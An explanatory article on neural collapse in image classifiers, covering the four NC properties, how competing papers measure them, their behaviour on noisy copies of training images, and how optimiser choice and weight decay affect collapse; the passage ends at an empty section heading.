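# Neural collapse in standardly trained networks and its stability under input noise

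## What a classifier learns after it stops making training errors

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that forms in image classifiers when training continues after the network already labels every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the representations of each class's images converge almost to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart and spread as widely as possible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

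### From an image to a label

An image classifier assigns each image one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, with 5,000 training images each. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network's input is a list of 3,072 numbers.

That list goes through a stack of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to every sum and passes the results on. Without the nonlinear functions, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. The last hidden layer outputs a new list of numbers, typically a few hundred long. These are the image's features, usually written h(x), where x is the image. Treating the features as coordinates makes each image a point in a space of a few hundred dimensions.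 Training moves these points by changing the weights in the layers.

A linear classifier sits on top of the other layers. It has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c for each class c. To score class c, it multiplies each feature by the matching entry of w_c, adds up the products, and adds b_c. It then predicts the class with the highest score. This makes the borders between classes flat in feature space. If no flat border can separate the features of cats from those of dogs, no choice of weight vectors will work, and the earlier layers have to change.

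Training adjusts the layers and the linear classifier together. Traditional machine learning, as Papyan and colleagues point out, often fitted only the classifier to a fixed set of features. The difference matters because neural collapse concerns both the positions of the features and the directions of the weight vectors.

### Why the loss keeps falling

Gradient descent, the usual training method, can't directly minimise the training error, the share of training images that the network labels incorrectly. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers some quantity, but such a small adjustment almost never changes a label, so the training error stays flat and gives no direction. Practitioners instead minimise a smooth substitute, most often the cross-entropy loss.

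The loss for an image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to its true class. The softmax computes these probabilities by raising e to the power of each class score and dividing each result by their total. This gives positive numbers that add up to one and can be read as probabilities. In an example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The loss is about 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and about 2.3 if it shows a dog.

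With two classes, the loss for an image depends only on the margin m, which is the score of the true class minus the score of the other class. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

| Margin m | Label | Probability on the true class | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | wrong | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | tie | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | right | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 | right | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | right | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 8 | right | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

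A classifier labels a training image correctly once the image's margin is positive. The image's loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps updating the network after the training errors are gone.

Some of the fall in loss after training errors reach zero can come from scaling up the linear classifier, which changes none of its predictions. Suppose a cat photograph scores 3 for cat and 1 for dog, a margin of 2. Doubling every weight and bias in the linear classifier changes the scores to 6 and 2, which raises the margin to 4 and lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.018. The border between cats and dogs doesn't move, so every image keeps its label. When all the training images are already classified correctly, doubling lowers the loss on every one of them, and it can be repeated indefinitely.

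Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does to a linear classifier on fixed data that a flat border can separate. No finite set of weights minimises the loss, so the weights grow without limit, though only as fast as the logarithm of the number of training steps. Their direction, which decides the labels, turns towards the border with the widest possible gap to the nearest training examples. The table shows why. Each image pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability still on the wrong class, so an image with margin 4 pulls about fifty times as hard as one with margin 8. As the weights grow, the images nearest the border come to supply almost all of the pull, and the border shifts to give them more room. The direction changes much more slowly than the loss falls, which is one reason why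 training long past zero error can still change a classifier.

The theorem covers fixed features, but Soudry and colleagues also trained a full convolutional network (the standard type for images) on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training images. At epoch 400 the training error was 0.07% and the average loss was 0.002. At epoch 2,000 the error was zero and the loss was 0.0001. At epoch 4,000 the error was still zero and the loss had fallen to 0.00003. The weights of the last layer grew by about a third between epochs 400 and 4,000, as one would expect from the doubling trick. The error on held-out images also fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%. Changing only the scale of the last layer leaves every label the same, so something else in the network must also have been changing.

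Many training recipes also include weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This limits their growth, so the network can't lower its loss indefinitely by scaling them up, and the arrangement of the features and weight vectors matters more.

### The terminal phase

Standard training means minimising the ordinary loss with some form of gradient descent on clean training images, that is, images as they appear in the dataset, without added noise or adversarial changes. The term is used mainly to distinguish this method from others, especially adversarial training, in which each step first alters the images to raise the loss and then trains on the altered versions.

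The terminal phase is the part of training after the training error has effectively reached zero, while the loss keeps falling. Papyan and colleagues defined it as starting when training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset with a thousand classes. They did not require 100% because several standard datasets contain mislabelled images, which sometimes keep a network from fitting the whole set. On CIFAR-10, the 99.9% threshold allows 50 misclassified images out of 50,000. By this standard, the network that Soudry and colleagues trained was already in its terminal phase at epoch 400 and stayed there for 3,600 more epochs.

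Reaching the phase after training errors stop takes deliberate effort. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained their networks for 400 epochs to reach it.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) treats neural collapse as a matter of degree, with signs that appear before the terminal phase begins and strengthen gradually during it. A long terminal phase does not guarantee much collapse. In Rupa's *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a network had 100% training accuracy from epoch 10, but its classes were still noticeably spread out after 600 epochs of cross-entropy training. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026), found that networks with almost no training error collapsed to very different extents depending on the variant of gradient descent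 and how it applied weight decay.

### The arrangement, drawn with three classes

For example, a network trained to classify images as cats, dogs or trucks, with equally many training images of each, has three class means. Each is the average of the features of all the training images in that class. The global mean is the average of the features of all the training images. Subtracting it from each class mean gives the centred class means, which can be pictured as three arrows from a common origin. Because these arrows average to zero, they always lie in one plane, however many dimensions the feature space has, so they can be drawn on paper.

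Early in training, the network's feature vectors for cat images are scattered loosely around their mean and may overlap with those for dog images. The vectors from the overall mean to each class mean differ in length. The angle between the cat and dog vectors may well be smaller than the angle between either and the truck vector, since cats and dogs look more alike.

Neural collapse consists of four changes to this drawing, which Papyan and colleagues labelled NC1 to NC4:

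- NC1, vanishing within-class variability: each cloud shrinks towards the tip of its arrow. Two photographs of quite different cats end up with nearly the same features.
- NC2, simplex class means: the arrows become equally long, and the angles between them become equal and as large as possible. With three classes that means 120 degrees, and the tips form an equilateral triangle.
- NC3, classifier weights aligned with class means: the weight vector of each class comes to point along that class's own arrow. If one rescales the set of weight vectors by a single factor, it matches the set of arrows.
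- NC4, decisions by nearest class mean: the label that the linear classifier gives to a feature vector comes to agree with a much simpler rule, which is to choose the class whose mean is closest.

At the end of the process, the paper shows three spokes at equal angles. All the cats are at the tip of one, all the dogs at the tip of another and all the trucks at the tip of the third, so cats are now no closer to dogs than to trucks. The borders between classes run halfway between the spokes and divide the plane into three equal wedges.

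The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. With two classes, the arrows point in opposite directions, and with four they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two arrows is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand it is barely more than 90 degrees.

Papyan and colleagues drew a similar picture from a real network, a 13-layer VGG model trained on CIFAR-10. They picked three of the ten classes at random and plotted their class means, their weight vectors and a sample of twenty features at epochs 2, 16, 65 and 350. In a ten-class simplex, the arrows for three classes do not lie in one plane. They are 96 degrees apart, slightly wider than the edges that meet at the corner of a box. Over the four snapshots, the features close in on their class means, the means move to the corners of the simplex, and the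 weight vectors align with them.

None of this was obvious in advance. The cross-entropy loss contains no term for angles or distances between classes, and a network with far more weights than training images can reach zero training error in very many ways. Papyan and colleagues remark that a scientist with ordinary statistical training would probably predict a fairly arbitrary classifier, different for every dataset and network design. NC3 is also odd because a class mean is an average of the features of training images, while a weight vector is an adjustable part of the scoring rule.

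### From clean images to noisy copies

The four properties describe the training images, but Papyan and colleagues also counted stability against random noise among the benefits of the arrangement. If the network maps every cat image to the same point, far from the nearest decision boundary, then a small shift in any direction should leave that point on the cat side.

This picture places the push in feature space, after the image has passed through the layers, but in practice noise usually enters in the pixels. If we add a small random number to each of the 3,072 values in a training photograph of a cat, a person would see the same cat, perhaps slightly grainy. The network passes the altered values through every layer, and each layer can shrink or amplify the disturbance. Standard training does not directly ensure either outcome, because the loss depends only on the features of the clean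 images. A network could in principle place each clean image exactly at the tip of its spoke and still send near-identical copies somewhere else.

Su and colleagues measured the same four properties on slightly noisy copies of the training images. They tested whether the arrangement that standard training produces on clean images also holds for these copies and, if so, up to what noise level.

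## How the geometry is measured

No real network reaches the ideal arrangement exactly, so Su and colleagues measured how close the noisy copies came to it. They took most of their measures from Papyan and colleagues, with small changes. Other researchers have changed the formulas more but kept the names NC1 to NC4, so the values of two versions of "NC1" can differ by a factor of sixty on the same features.

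### Means and scatter

The training set has C classes of equal size, and the network's last hidden layer outputs p features, often 512. The mean feature vector of class c is μ_c, the global mean is μ_G, and the centred class mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G. The centred class means add up to zero, as in the three-class drawing.

Two tables of p × p numbers describe how the features spread around these points:

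Σ_W = average over all images of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over all classes of m_c m_cᵀ

Here h is an image's feature vector and c is its class. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product is a p × p table. Σ_W is the within-class covariance. Its diagonal entries are the variances of individual features around the class means, and its other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. Σ_B, the between-class covariance, describes in the same way how the class means vary around the global mean. The sum of Σ_W and Σ_B is Σ_T, the covariance of all the features around the global mean.

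The trace of a table, written Tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. Tr(Σ_W) is the average squared distance between an image's features and its class mean, and Tr(Σ_B) is the average squared length of the centred class means. To compute these quantities, researchers save the network at chosen epochs, pass every training image through each saved copy and average the results.

### The simplex and its angle

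The angle in the simplex follows from a short calculation. Suppose the C centred class means all have length r and every pair has the same cosine k. Since they add up to zero, the inner product of any one of them with the sum of them all is zero. That inner product contains r² once, from the vector with itself, and r²k from each of the other C − 1 vectors. So

r² + (C − 1) r² k = 0, which gives k = −1/(C − 1).

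The widest equal angle that C vectors can form has cosine −1/(C − 1). If every pair among C unit vectors has cosine k, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)k. This can't be negative, so k can't be less than −1/(C − 1).

Papyan and colleagues write the simplex as the columns of a C × C matrix:

M = √(C/(C − 1)) · (I − J/C)

I is the identity matrix and J is the all-ones matrix. The columns of I are C perpendicular unit vectors. Subtracting J/C removes their mean from each, and the factor in front restores their length to one. For three classes, the first column is (0.816, −0.408, −0.408), and the others are rearrangements of it. Any two columns have inner product −0.5, so the angle between them is 120 degrees. Any rotated, reflected or rescaled copy also counts as a simplex, including one inside a larger feature space.

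Subtracting the global mean from perpendicular class means of equal length always turns them into a simplex. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (Tirer and Bruna, 2022) studies a simplified model in which perpendicular means are the best solution under some conditions, and defines separate distances to the perpendicular arrangement and to the simplex. With ten classes, perpendicular means are 0.32 from the simplex on the paper's scale before centring and exactly 0 from it afterwards.

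### The standard measure for each property

**NC1.** Under NC1 the within-class covariance shrinks to zero. Its raw size is a poor yardstick, because a network can multiply every feature by ten and divide the classifier weights by ten without changing a single score, and this multiplies Σ_W by a hundred. Papyan and colleagues compare it with the spread of the class means instead:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

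The raised plus marks the pseudo-inverse, a form of inverse that exists for every matrix. Σ_B has no ordinary inverse in a network with more features than classes, because its centred class means add up to zero and so span at most C − 1 directions. The pseudo-inverse inverts Σ_B along the directions where the class means vary and is zero along the rest. NC1 is therefore a sum of C − 1 ratios, divided by C. Each ratio is the within-class variance along one of the main directions of Σ_B divided by the between-class variance along it. Papyan and colleagues describe the sum as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, which statisticians have long used to predict misclassification.

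NC1 can be worked out by hand for the three-class drawing. The centred class means are at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), so they have unit length and are 120 degrees apart. The between-class variance is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.5 horizontally and (0 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.5 vertically. If the features scatter around their class means independently in each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the within-class variance is 0.01 in each direction. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is then 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 in each direction, and adding the two ratios and dividing by three, the number of classes, gives an NC1 of about 0.013. The border between two classes is 0.87 from either mean, more than eight standard deviations, so the classes practically never overlap even at this modest-looking value. Halving the standard deviation would divide NC1 by four.

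**NC2.** Two numbers cover NC2, since a simplex needs equal lengths and equal, maximal angles:

- Lengths: the standard deviation of the C lengths ‖m_c‖, divided by their average.
- Angles: the average over all pairs of classes of |cos(m_c, m_c′) + 1/(C − 1)|.

Both measures are zero for a perfect simplex. The absolute value is essential because centred means of equal length always have an average cosine of −1/(C − 1), whatever their arrangement. For example, if four arrows point north, east, south and west, each has cosines of 0, 0 and −1 with the other three. These average to −1/3, as in a regular tetrahedron, but their absolute deviations from −1/3 average to 0.44.

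The angle measure starts out small when there are many classes. For a hundred classes the target cosine is −0.01, and means pointing in random directions in 512 dimensions would have cosines that differ from this target by about 0.035 on average. A value of 0.03 would therefore indicate good progress with ten classes but almost none with a hundred. Papyan and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the cosines, and they compute all these numbers for the classifier's weight vectors as well as for the means.

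**NC3** is measured as the sum of squared differences between two matrices, one with the C weight vectors as columns and the other with the centred class means. Each matrix is first divided by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to remove differences in overall scale. The measure is zero when the weight vectors are a rescaled copy of the centred class means.

**NC4** is the share of images for which the linear classifier picks a different class from the one whose mean is nearest to the image's features. Papyan and colleagues measured it on test images, using class means from the training images. The two methods can agree on the wrong class.

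A line of algebra connects NC4 with the other properties. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨m_c, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖m_c‖²

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if the centred means have equal lengths. The nearest class mean is then the one with the largest inner product ⟨m_c, h − μ_G⟩. A linear classifier computes exactly this, up to scale, if its weight vectors are proportional to the centred means and its biases correct for the global mean. In that case it matches the nearest-mean rule at every point of the feature space, including points far from any training image.

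### One name, several numbers

Su and colleagues leave out the division by C in NC1. Their value for the three-class example would be 0.04, and for any ten-class dataset it is ten times what Papyan and colleagues would report. Dividing Su and colleagues' values by C corrects for this.

The pseudo-inverse version differs more from the plain ratio of traces, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which Rupa uses as NC1. The ratio includes scatter in every direction, while the pseudo-inverse version includes only scatter within the span of the class means. With ten classes and 512 features, the means span only 9 directions, so the features can spread in the other 503 without affecting the pseudo-inverse version.

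Suppose the ten centred means form a simplex and each has unit length, and the features scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the 512 coordinates. The total between-class variance is 1, shared equally over 9 directions, so each has 1/9. The pseudo-inverse measure is then 9 × (0.0001 × 9)/10, or about 0.0008, and the trace ratio is 512 × 0.0001/1, or about 0.05. Rupa counts a ReLU network as collapsed once the trace ratio falls below 0.01, and allows 0.05 for some other activations and for shallow networks, which settle between 0.03 and 0.08. By the 0.01 threshold this network hasn't collapsed, although its pseudo-inverse measure is more than ten times below that threshold.

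The number of classes also affects the pseudo-inverse version. With a hundred classes and the same scatter and unit-length means, it rises to about 0.01, while the trace ratio stays at 0.05. Values from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, are therefore not directly comparable, even when computed with the same formula.

Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, showed that the pseudo-inverse version and the trace ratio diverge in real training. Features can spread in any direction perpendicular to all the weight vectors without changing a score. Such a direction always exists when the feature space has more dimensions than there are classes. Xu and Liu proved that Σ_W can then be made arbitrarily large without changing the loss or Σ_B, provided the loss doesn't penalise the features themselves. When they trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer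 convolutional network, on ImageNet, the within-class scatter inside the span of the class means fell steadily, while the scatter outside it kept growing. They also trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 under three recipes, each reaching at least 92.1% test accuracy. The pseudo-inverse version fell in all three, but the trace ratio showed no consistent trend.

Showing that images of one class land on nearly the same point requires the trace ratio or something like it. The pseudo-inverse version is better for showing that classes have become easy to separate, because a collapsed classifier's weight vectors lie inside the span of the class means, so scatter outside that span can't change a label.

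The pseudo-inverse is also sensitive to rounding errors, which leave tiny nonzero eigenvalues where Σ_B should have zeros. Dividing by them produces huge numbers, so the software has to discard everything below some threshold. Xu and Liu point out that the right threshold varies with the network, dataset and training method. Keeping only the C − 1 largest eigenvalues helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because some legitimate eigenvalues are also small enough to inflate the total. In their ImageNet network, the 999th was only about 0.002.

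They propose dividing by the total covariance, which is better behaved. Their Variability Collapse Index is

VCI = 1 − Tr(Σ_T⁺ Σ_B)/(C − 1)

when there are at least C − 1 features. It is zero for full collapse and can't exceed one. It comes from the lowest squared error that any linear classifier could reach on the features, so it stays the same under every invertible linear change of the features. The pseudo-inverse version of NC1 doesn't. Xu and Liu give a two-dimensional case in which the class means vary only horizontally and the within-class variance is 1 in both directions. A shear that slides each point sideways by its height mixes vertical scatter into the horizontal direction and doubles NC1 from 1 to 2, though a newly fitted classifier could undo the shear completely. That makes VCI suitable for judging how well features transfer to new tasks, which was their purpose. It is less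 suitable for judging a finished network on noisy images, because the network can't refit its classifier when the noise arrives.

Other measures ignore the size of the scatter. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos et al., 2026) uses the effective rank of each class's covariance, roughly the number of directions in which the class's features vary, and treats lower values as stronger collapse. The table applies each formula to the three-class example, the ten-class example, and a third case in which the scatter outside the span of the means is five times wider.

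| Measure of within-class scatter | 3 classes in the plane, scatter 0.1 | 10 classes, 512 features, scatter 0.01 | The same, with scatter 0.05 outside the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C, Papyan and colleagues | 0.013 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺), Su and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), Rupa | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| VCI, Xu and Liu | 0.02 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Effective rank, Koromilas and colleagues | 2 | 512 | 505 |

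In the last column, a typical feature vector is further from its class mean than the class mean is from the global mean. Three of the five measures don't reflect this, and the effective rank even improves slightly.

In the networks that Koromilas and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the ranking of the training losses depended on the measure. Ordinary cross-entropy did worse than one of their own losses on average within-class effective rank, 22.5 against 4.0. It did better on a measure of the information shared between weights and means, 0.98 against 0.95, where 1 is ideal. They argue that the information measure mostly reflects overall redundancy in the features and is a poor guide to the geometry.

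Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) report a starker disagreement between measures in *Topological Neural Collapse*. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets. For each class, they computed how strongly every pair of units in a layer correlates across that class's images, summarised the correlations as a graph, and compared the graphs from two random halves of the class. On CIFAR-10, the usual NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034, while the difference between the two halves grew to 61 times its initial value. Units that output nothing for some classes distort the graphs, but the rise on CIFAR-10 was still 47-fold after the most affected units were removed. The two findings are compatible because a correlation stays the same when a unit's variation shrinks by a constant factor, so the graphs describe the pattern of the remaining scatter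 but not its size. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto acknowledge that it is still an open question whether collapse itself causes the change in pattern.

Papers also measure the other properties in different ways. Suppose a ten-class network has weight vectors of equal length and centred class means of equal length, with each weight vector 8 degrees from its class mean (a cosine of 0.99). NC3 is 0.02 by the formula of Papyan and colleagues and 0.14 by that of Tirer and Bruna, who take the square root. It is 0.45 for Su and colleagues, who rescale each vector separately, add up the squared differences and take the root, and 0.01 for Rupa, who subtracts the average cosine from one. Rescaling each vector separately also hides unequal lengths, because a weight vector twice as long as the rest adds nothing to the measure if it points in the same direction as its class mean.

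*Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) measures NC2 on the classifier weights alone. For NC3, it multiplies the weight matrix by the matrix of centred means and compares the product with a simplex. The product can match the simplex perfectly even when the weights and means are not aligned, because doubling the means in one direction and halving the weights in the same direction leaves it unchanged. The meaning of NC4 also varies. Koromilas and colleagues use it to mean that all the classifier's biases are equal, while *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) treats it as a behavioural consequence and omits it, using eight measures for the other three properties.

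No threshold on any of these measures is enough to establish that a network has collapsed. Zhao and colleagues note that in finite training the measures level off at small nonzero values, which can create an illusion of collapse. They add a test, NC0, that can rule collapse out. Weight vectors that form a simplex must sum to zero, so a network can't be approaching full collapse if the sum of its weight vectors stays away from zero. A sum near zero doesn't establish collapse, because vectors that don't form a simplex can also cancel.

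Their results also show why NC1 alone isn't enough. When they trained the same network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with six variants of gradient descent, NC1 fell by more than 95% from its starting value in all six. But NC2 fell by 63% with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and rose by 44% with SignumW, a variant that uses only the sign of each update and applies weight decay separately.

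### Choosing the class means for perturbed images

Adding noise to the training images produces a second set of features with the same labels. The formulas can use class means from either set. Su and colleagues recompute the means from the perturbed images for NC1 to NC4, which measures whether the perturbed features form a collapsed simplex of their own. The classifier weights are not retrained, so NC3 compares the recomputed means with the original weights.

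Two additional quantities compare the perturbed features with the clean class means. The matching rate is the share of perturbed images that the network assigns to the class with the nearest clean mean. The nearest-mean accuracy is the share whose nearest clean mean is that of their true class.

The choice matters most when a perturbation moves all the features by the same vector t. Every class mean and the global mean then move by t too, so the centred class means m_c = μ_c − μ_G and the differences h − μ_c don't change. Both covariances therefore stay the same, and since the weights are also fixed, NC1, NC2 and NC3 keep exactly their clean values for any t. However, the score of each class c changes by ⟨w_c, t⟩.

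In the three-class example, suppose the weight vectors equal the class means and the biases are zero. Shifting every feature vector 1.5 to the right, without changing the weights, moves the dogs from around (−0.5, 0.866) to around (1.0, 0.866). Their score is then 1.0 for cat and 0.25 for dog, so the network labels them cats. By symmetry, it labels the trucks cats too.

| Quantity | Clean features | All features shifted by 1.5 |
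|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| NC2, lengths and angles | 0 | 0 |
| NC3 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 33% |
| NC4 with recomputed means | 0% | 67% |
| Matching rate with clean means | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest-mean accuracy with clean means | 100% | 33% |

NC4 detects the shift when the means are recomputed, because the new means move with the features while the classifier's decision boundaries stay fixed. The matching rate with clean means does not detect it, because a fully collapsed classifier agrees with the nearest-clean-mean rule everywhere, so the two rules make the same mistakes after the shift. This matters in practice when reading reports that NC1 to NC3 barely changed, since strong input noise does displace the features substantially.

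By contrast, noise that sends each copy in its own direction hardly moves the class means, because the displacements largely cancel in an average over thousands of images. The added scatter can then show up only in NC1, and the pseudo-inverse version counts only the part inside the span of the means. Noise could turn the second column of the earlier table into the third without changing the NC1 that Su and colleagues computed. None of these measures pairs a noisy copy with its clean original, so the distance that individual images travel needs a separate measurement.

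### Comparing the clean and the perturbed simplex

Su and colleagues define two average angles to compare the clean and perturbed arrangements. Simplex similarity is the angle between a class's clean centred mean and its perturbed centred mean, averaged over the classes. Despite its name, it equals zero when the arrangements coincide. The non-centred angular distance is calculated the same way, but without subtracting either global mean from the class means.

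In the shifted example, the centred angle is 0 degrees because centring removes the shift. The uncentred angle is 0 degrees for cats and 79 degrees for both dogs and trucks, an average of 53 degrees. A gap between the centred and uncentred angles indicates a common shift. If a perturbation instead rotated the whole simplex around the global mean, NC1 and NC2 would not change, but the centred angle would equal the angle of rotation if the rotation was in the plane. For scale, two classes in a ten-class simplex are 96 degrees apart, and Su and colleagues treat 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, as a small deviation.

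Uncentred angles are harder to read when the global mean is far from zero, which is common because many networks end in units that never output negative numbers. Suppose three classes, including cats and dogs, have unit-length centred means that are 120 degrees apart and perpendicular to a global mean of length 5. If a perturbation moved the cat mean to the dog mean's old position, the cat mean would turn by 120 degrees measured from the old global mean, but by only about 20 degrees measured from zero.

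Neither angle depends on the length of the feature vectors. If a perturbation halved every feature vector, both angles would be zero, and NC1, NC3 and the relative spread of lengths that Papyan and colleagues use for NC2 would not change. Su and colleagues instead use the plain standard deviation of the lengths, which would halve and look like an improvement. If the biases were zero, every predicted label would also stay the same, but the loss would rise because every margin would halve.

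## What the measurements show on training and unseen images

In the largest early experiment on collapse, Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks and tracked the measures across epochs. The results on training images were very regular. Results on images outside the training set are much less regular, and researchers still disagree about some of them.

### The founding experiment

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on each of seven datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes of larger photographs) and ImageNet. VGG is a plain stack of layers, ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block, and DenseNet feeds each layer the outputs of many earlier ones. The team chose the depths by trial and error, from 11 layers for the easier datasets to 250 for some DenseNets.

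To make collapse easier to see, the researchers used the same number of images in every class, cutting MNIST to 5,000 per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600. They also left out data augmentation, the random crops and flips that most practical recipes apply to training images, because it increases the scatter within classes and keeps NC1 higher. Rupa avoided it for the same reason.

Papyan and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, and weight decay, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the six smaller datasets. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, tenfold twice during training. For each network they tried 25 starting learning rates on each smaller dataset and 10 on ImageNet, which gives 18 × 25 + 3 × 10 = 480 runs. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and network, they kept and plotted the run with the lowest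 test error at the last epoch. The other 459 runs were part of the search for a good learning rate. The evidence for collapse therefore comes from 21 networks, though these were selected for accuracy rather than for collapse.

As training went on, the lengths and angles of the class means and of the weight vectors moved towards those of a simplex, and the gap between the two sets narrowed. NC1, plotted on a logarithmic scale, kept falling well after the training error had reached zero. On test images, the linear classifier agreed more and more often with the nearest-mean rule. Much of the change in every measure came in the terminal phase, when the predicted labels of the training images had stopped changing.

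None of the measures reached its limit. When Zhao and colleagues followed the same recipe with a nine-layer ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, NC1 ended at 0.05, NC2 at 0.29 and NC3 at 0.35. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) repeated the experiment on five of the datasets and confirmed collapse in most settings, but the scatter within classes didn't become negligible with VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They measured scatter with the plain ratio of traces, so the formula may explain part of the difference.

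### Optimiser and weight decay

For several years most explanations of collapse ignored the optimiser, the variant of gradient descent used to update the weights. Zhao and colleagues tested six optimisers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a nine-layer ResNet and a nine-layer VGG. For each combination of optimiser, dataset and network, they tried 108 settings of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. That makes 3,888 runs of 200 epochs, minus those in which heavy weight decay stopped the network from learning.

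Their main finding concerns a detail of how weight decay enters the update. In the coupled form, the optimiser adds a small multiple of each weight to that weight's gradient and then processes the sum like any other gradient. In the decoupled form, it computes the update from the loss alone and shrinks the weights in a separate step. For plain gradient descent the two are equivalent. They differ for Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Adam with decoupled decay goes by the name AdamW, and SGDW and SignumW are the decoupled versions of SGD and Signum. These are the final values for the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, where NC0 is the squared length of the sum of the weight vectors, divided by the number of classes:

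| Optimiser | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | decoupled | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

The sum of the weight vectors is the easiest quantity to analyse. For a single image with features h, the cross-entropy gradient on the weight vector of class c is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the network's probability for class c, and y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The p_c and the y_c each add up to one, so the gradients add up to zero across classes. Under SGD the loss therefore never changes the sum of the weight vectors, and only weight decay does, shrinking it exponentially. Zhao and colleagues prove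 this for both coupled and decoupled weight decay. Coupled decay also builds up in the momentum term, to roughly ten times its single-step strength at the usual momentum of 0.9. This fits the large gap between SGD and SGDW in the NC0 column.

Optimisers that use only the sign of each gradient upset this balance. With ten classes whose features already form a simplex, each update raises the weight of one class in each feature direction and lowers the other nine by the same amount, so the sum of the weights in that direction falls by eight times the step size. Zhao and colleagues prove, for fixed collapsed features and C classes, that under decoupled weight decay of strength λ the squared length of the sum settles at (C − 2)²/λ², which is nonzero when C > 2. Coupled decay can eventually flip the sign of an update as the weights grow, and the sum can then return to zero if the learning rate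 shrinks suitably.

Networks trained with AdamW can collapse by some measures but not others. Among runs with more than 99% training accuracy, Zhao and colleagues picked the one with the lowest NC3 for each optimiser. The AdamW run had an NC1 of 0.01 and the lowest NC2 of the four they list, 0.14, but its NC3 was 0.49, against 0.10 to 0.17 for SGD, SGDW and Adam. Its classes shrank and its class means spread out, but its weight vectors did not line up with those means. NC4 held whenever training accuracy came close to 100%, regardless of the other measures, so agreement with the nearest-mean rule on the training images is poor evidence of collapse.

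Zhao and colleagues also conclude that some weight decay is essential for collapse in training runs of practical length. This seems to conflict with results from Ji and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 and three datasets of small greyscale images. In *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, Kothapalli, Rasromani and Awatramani (2022) take those results as a sign that cross-entropy is enough without any added penalty. Zhao and colleagues accept that a network without weight decay might eventually collapse, so the disagreement is mostly about how long collapse takes, which matters to anyone who wants to assume that a given network has collapsed.

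### Depth, activation and feature length

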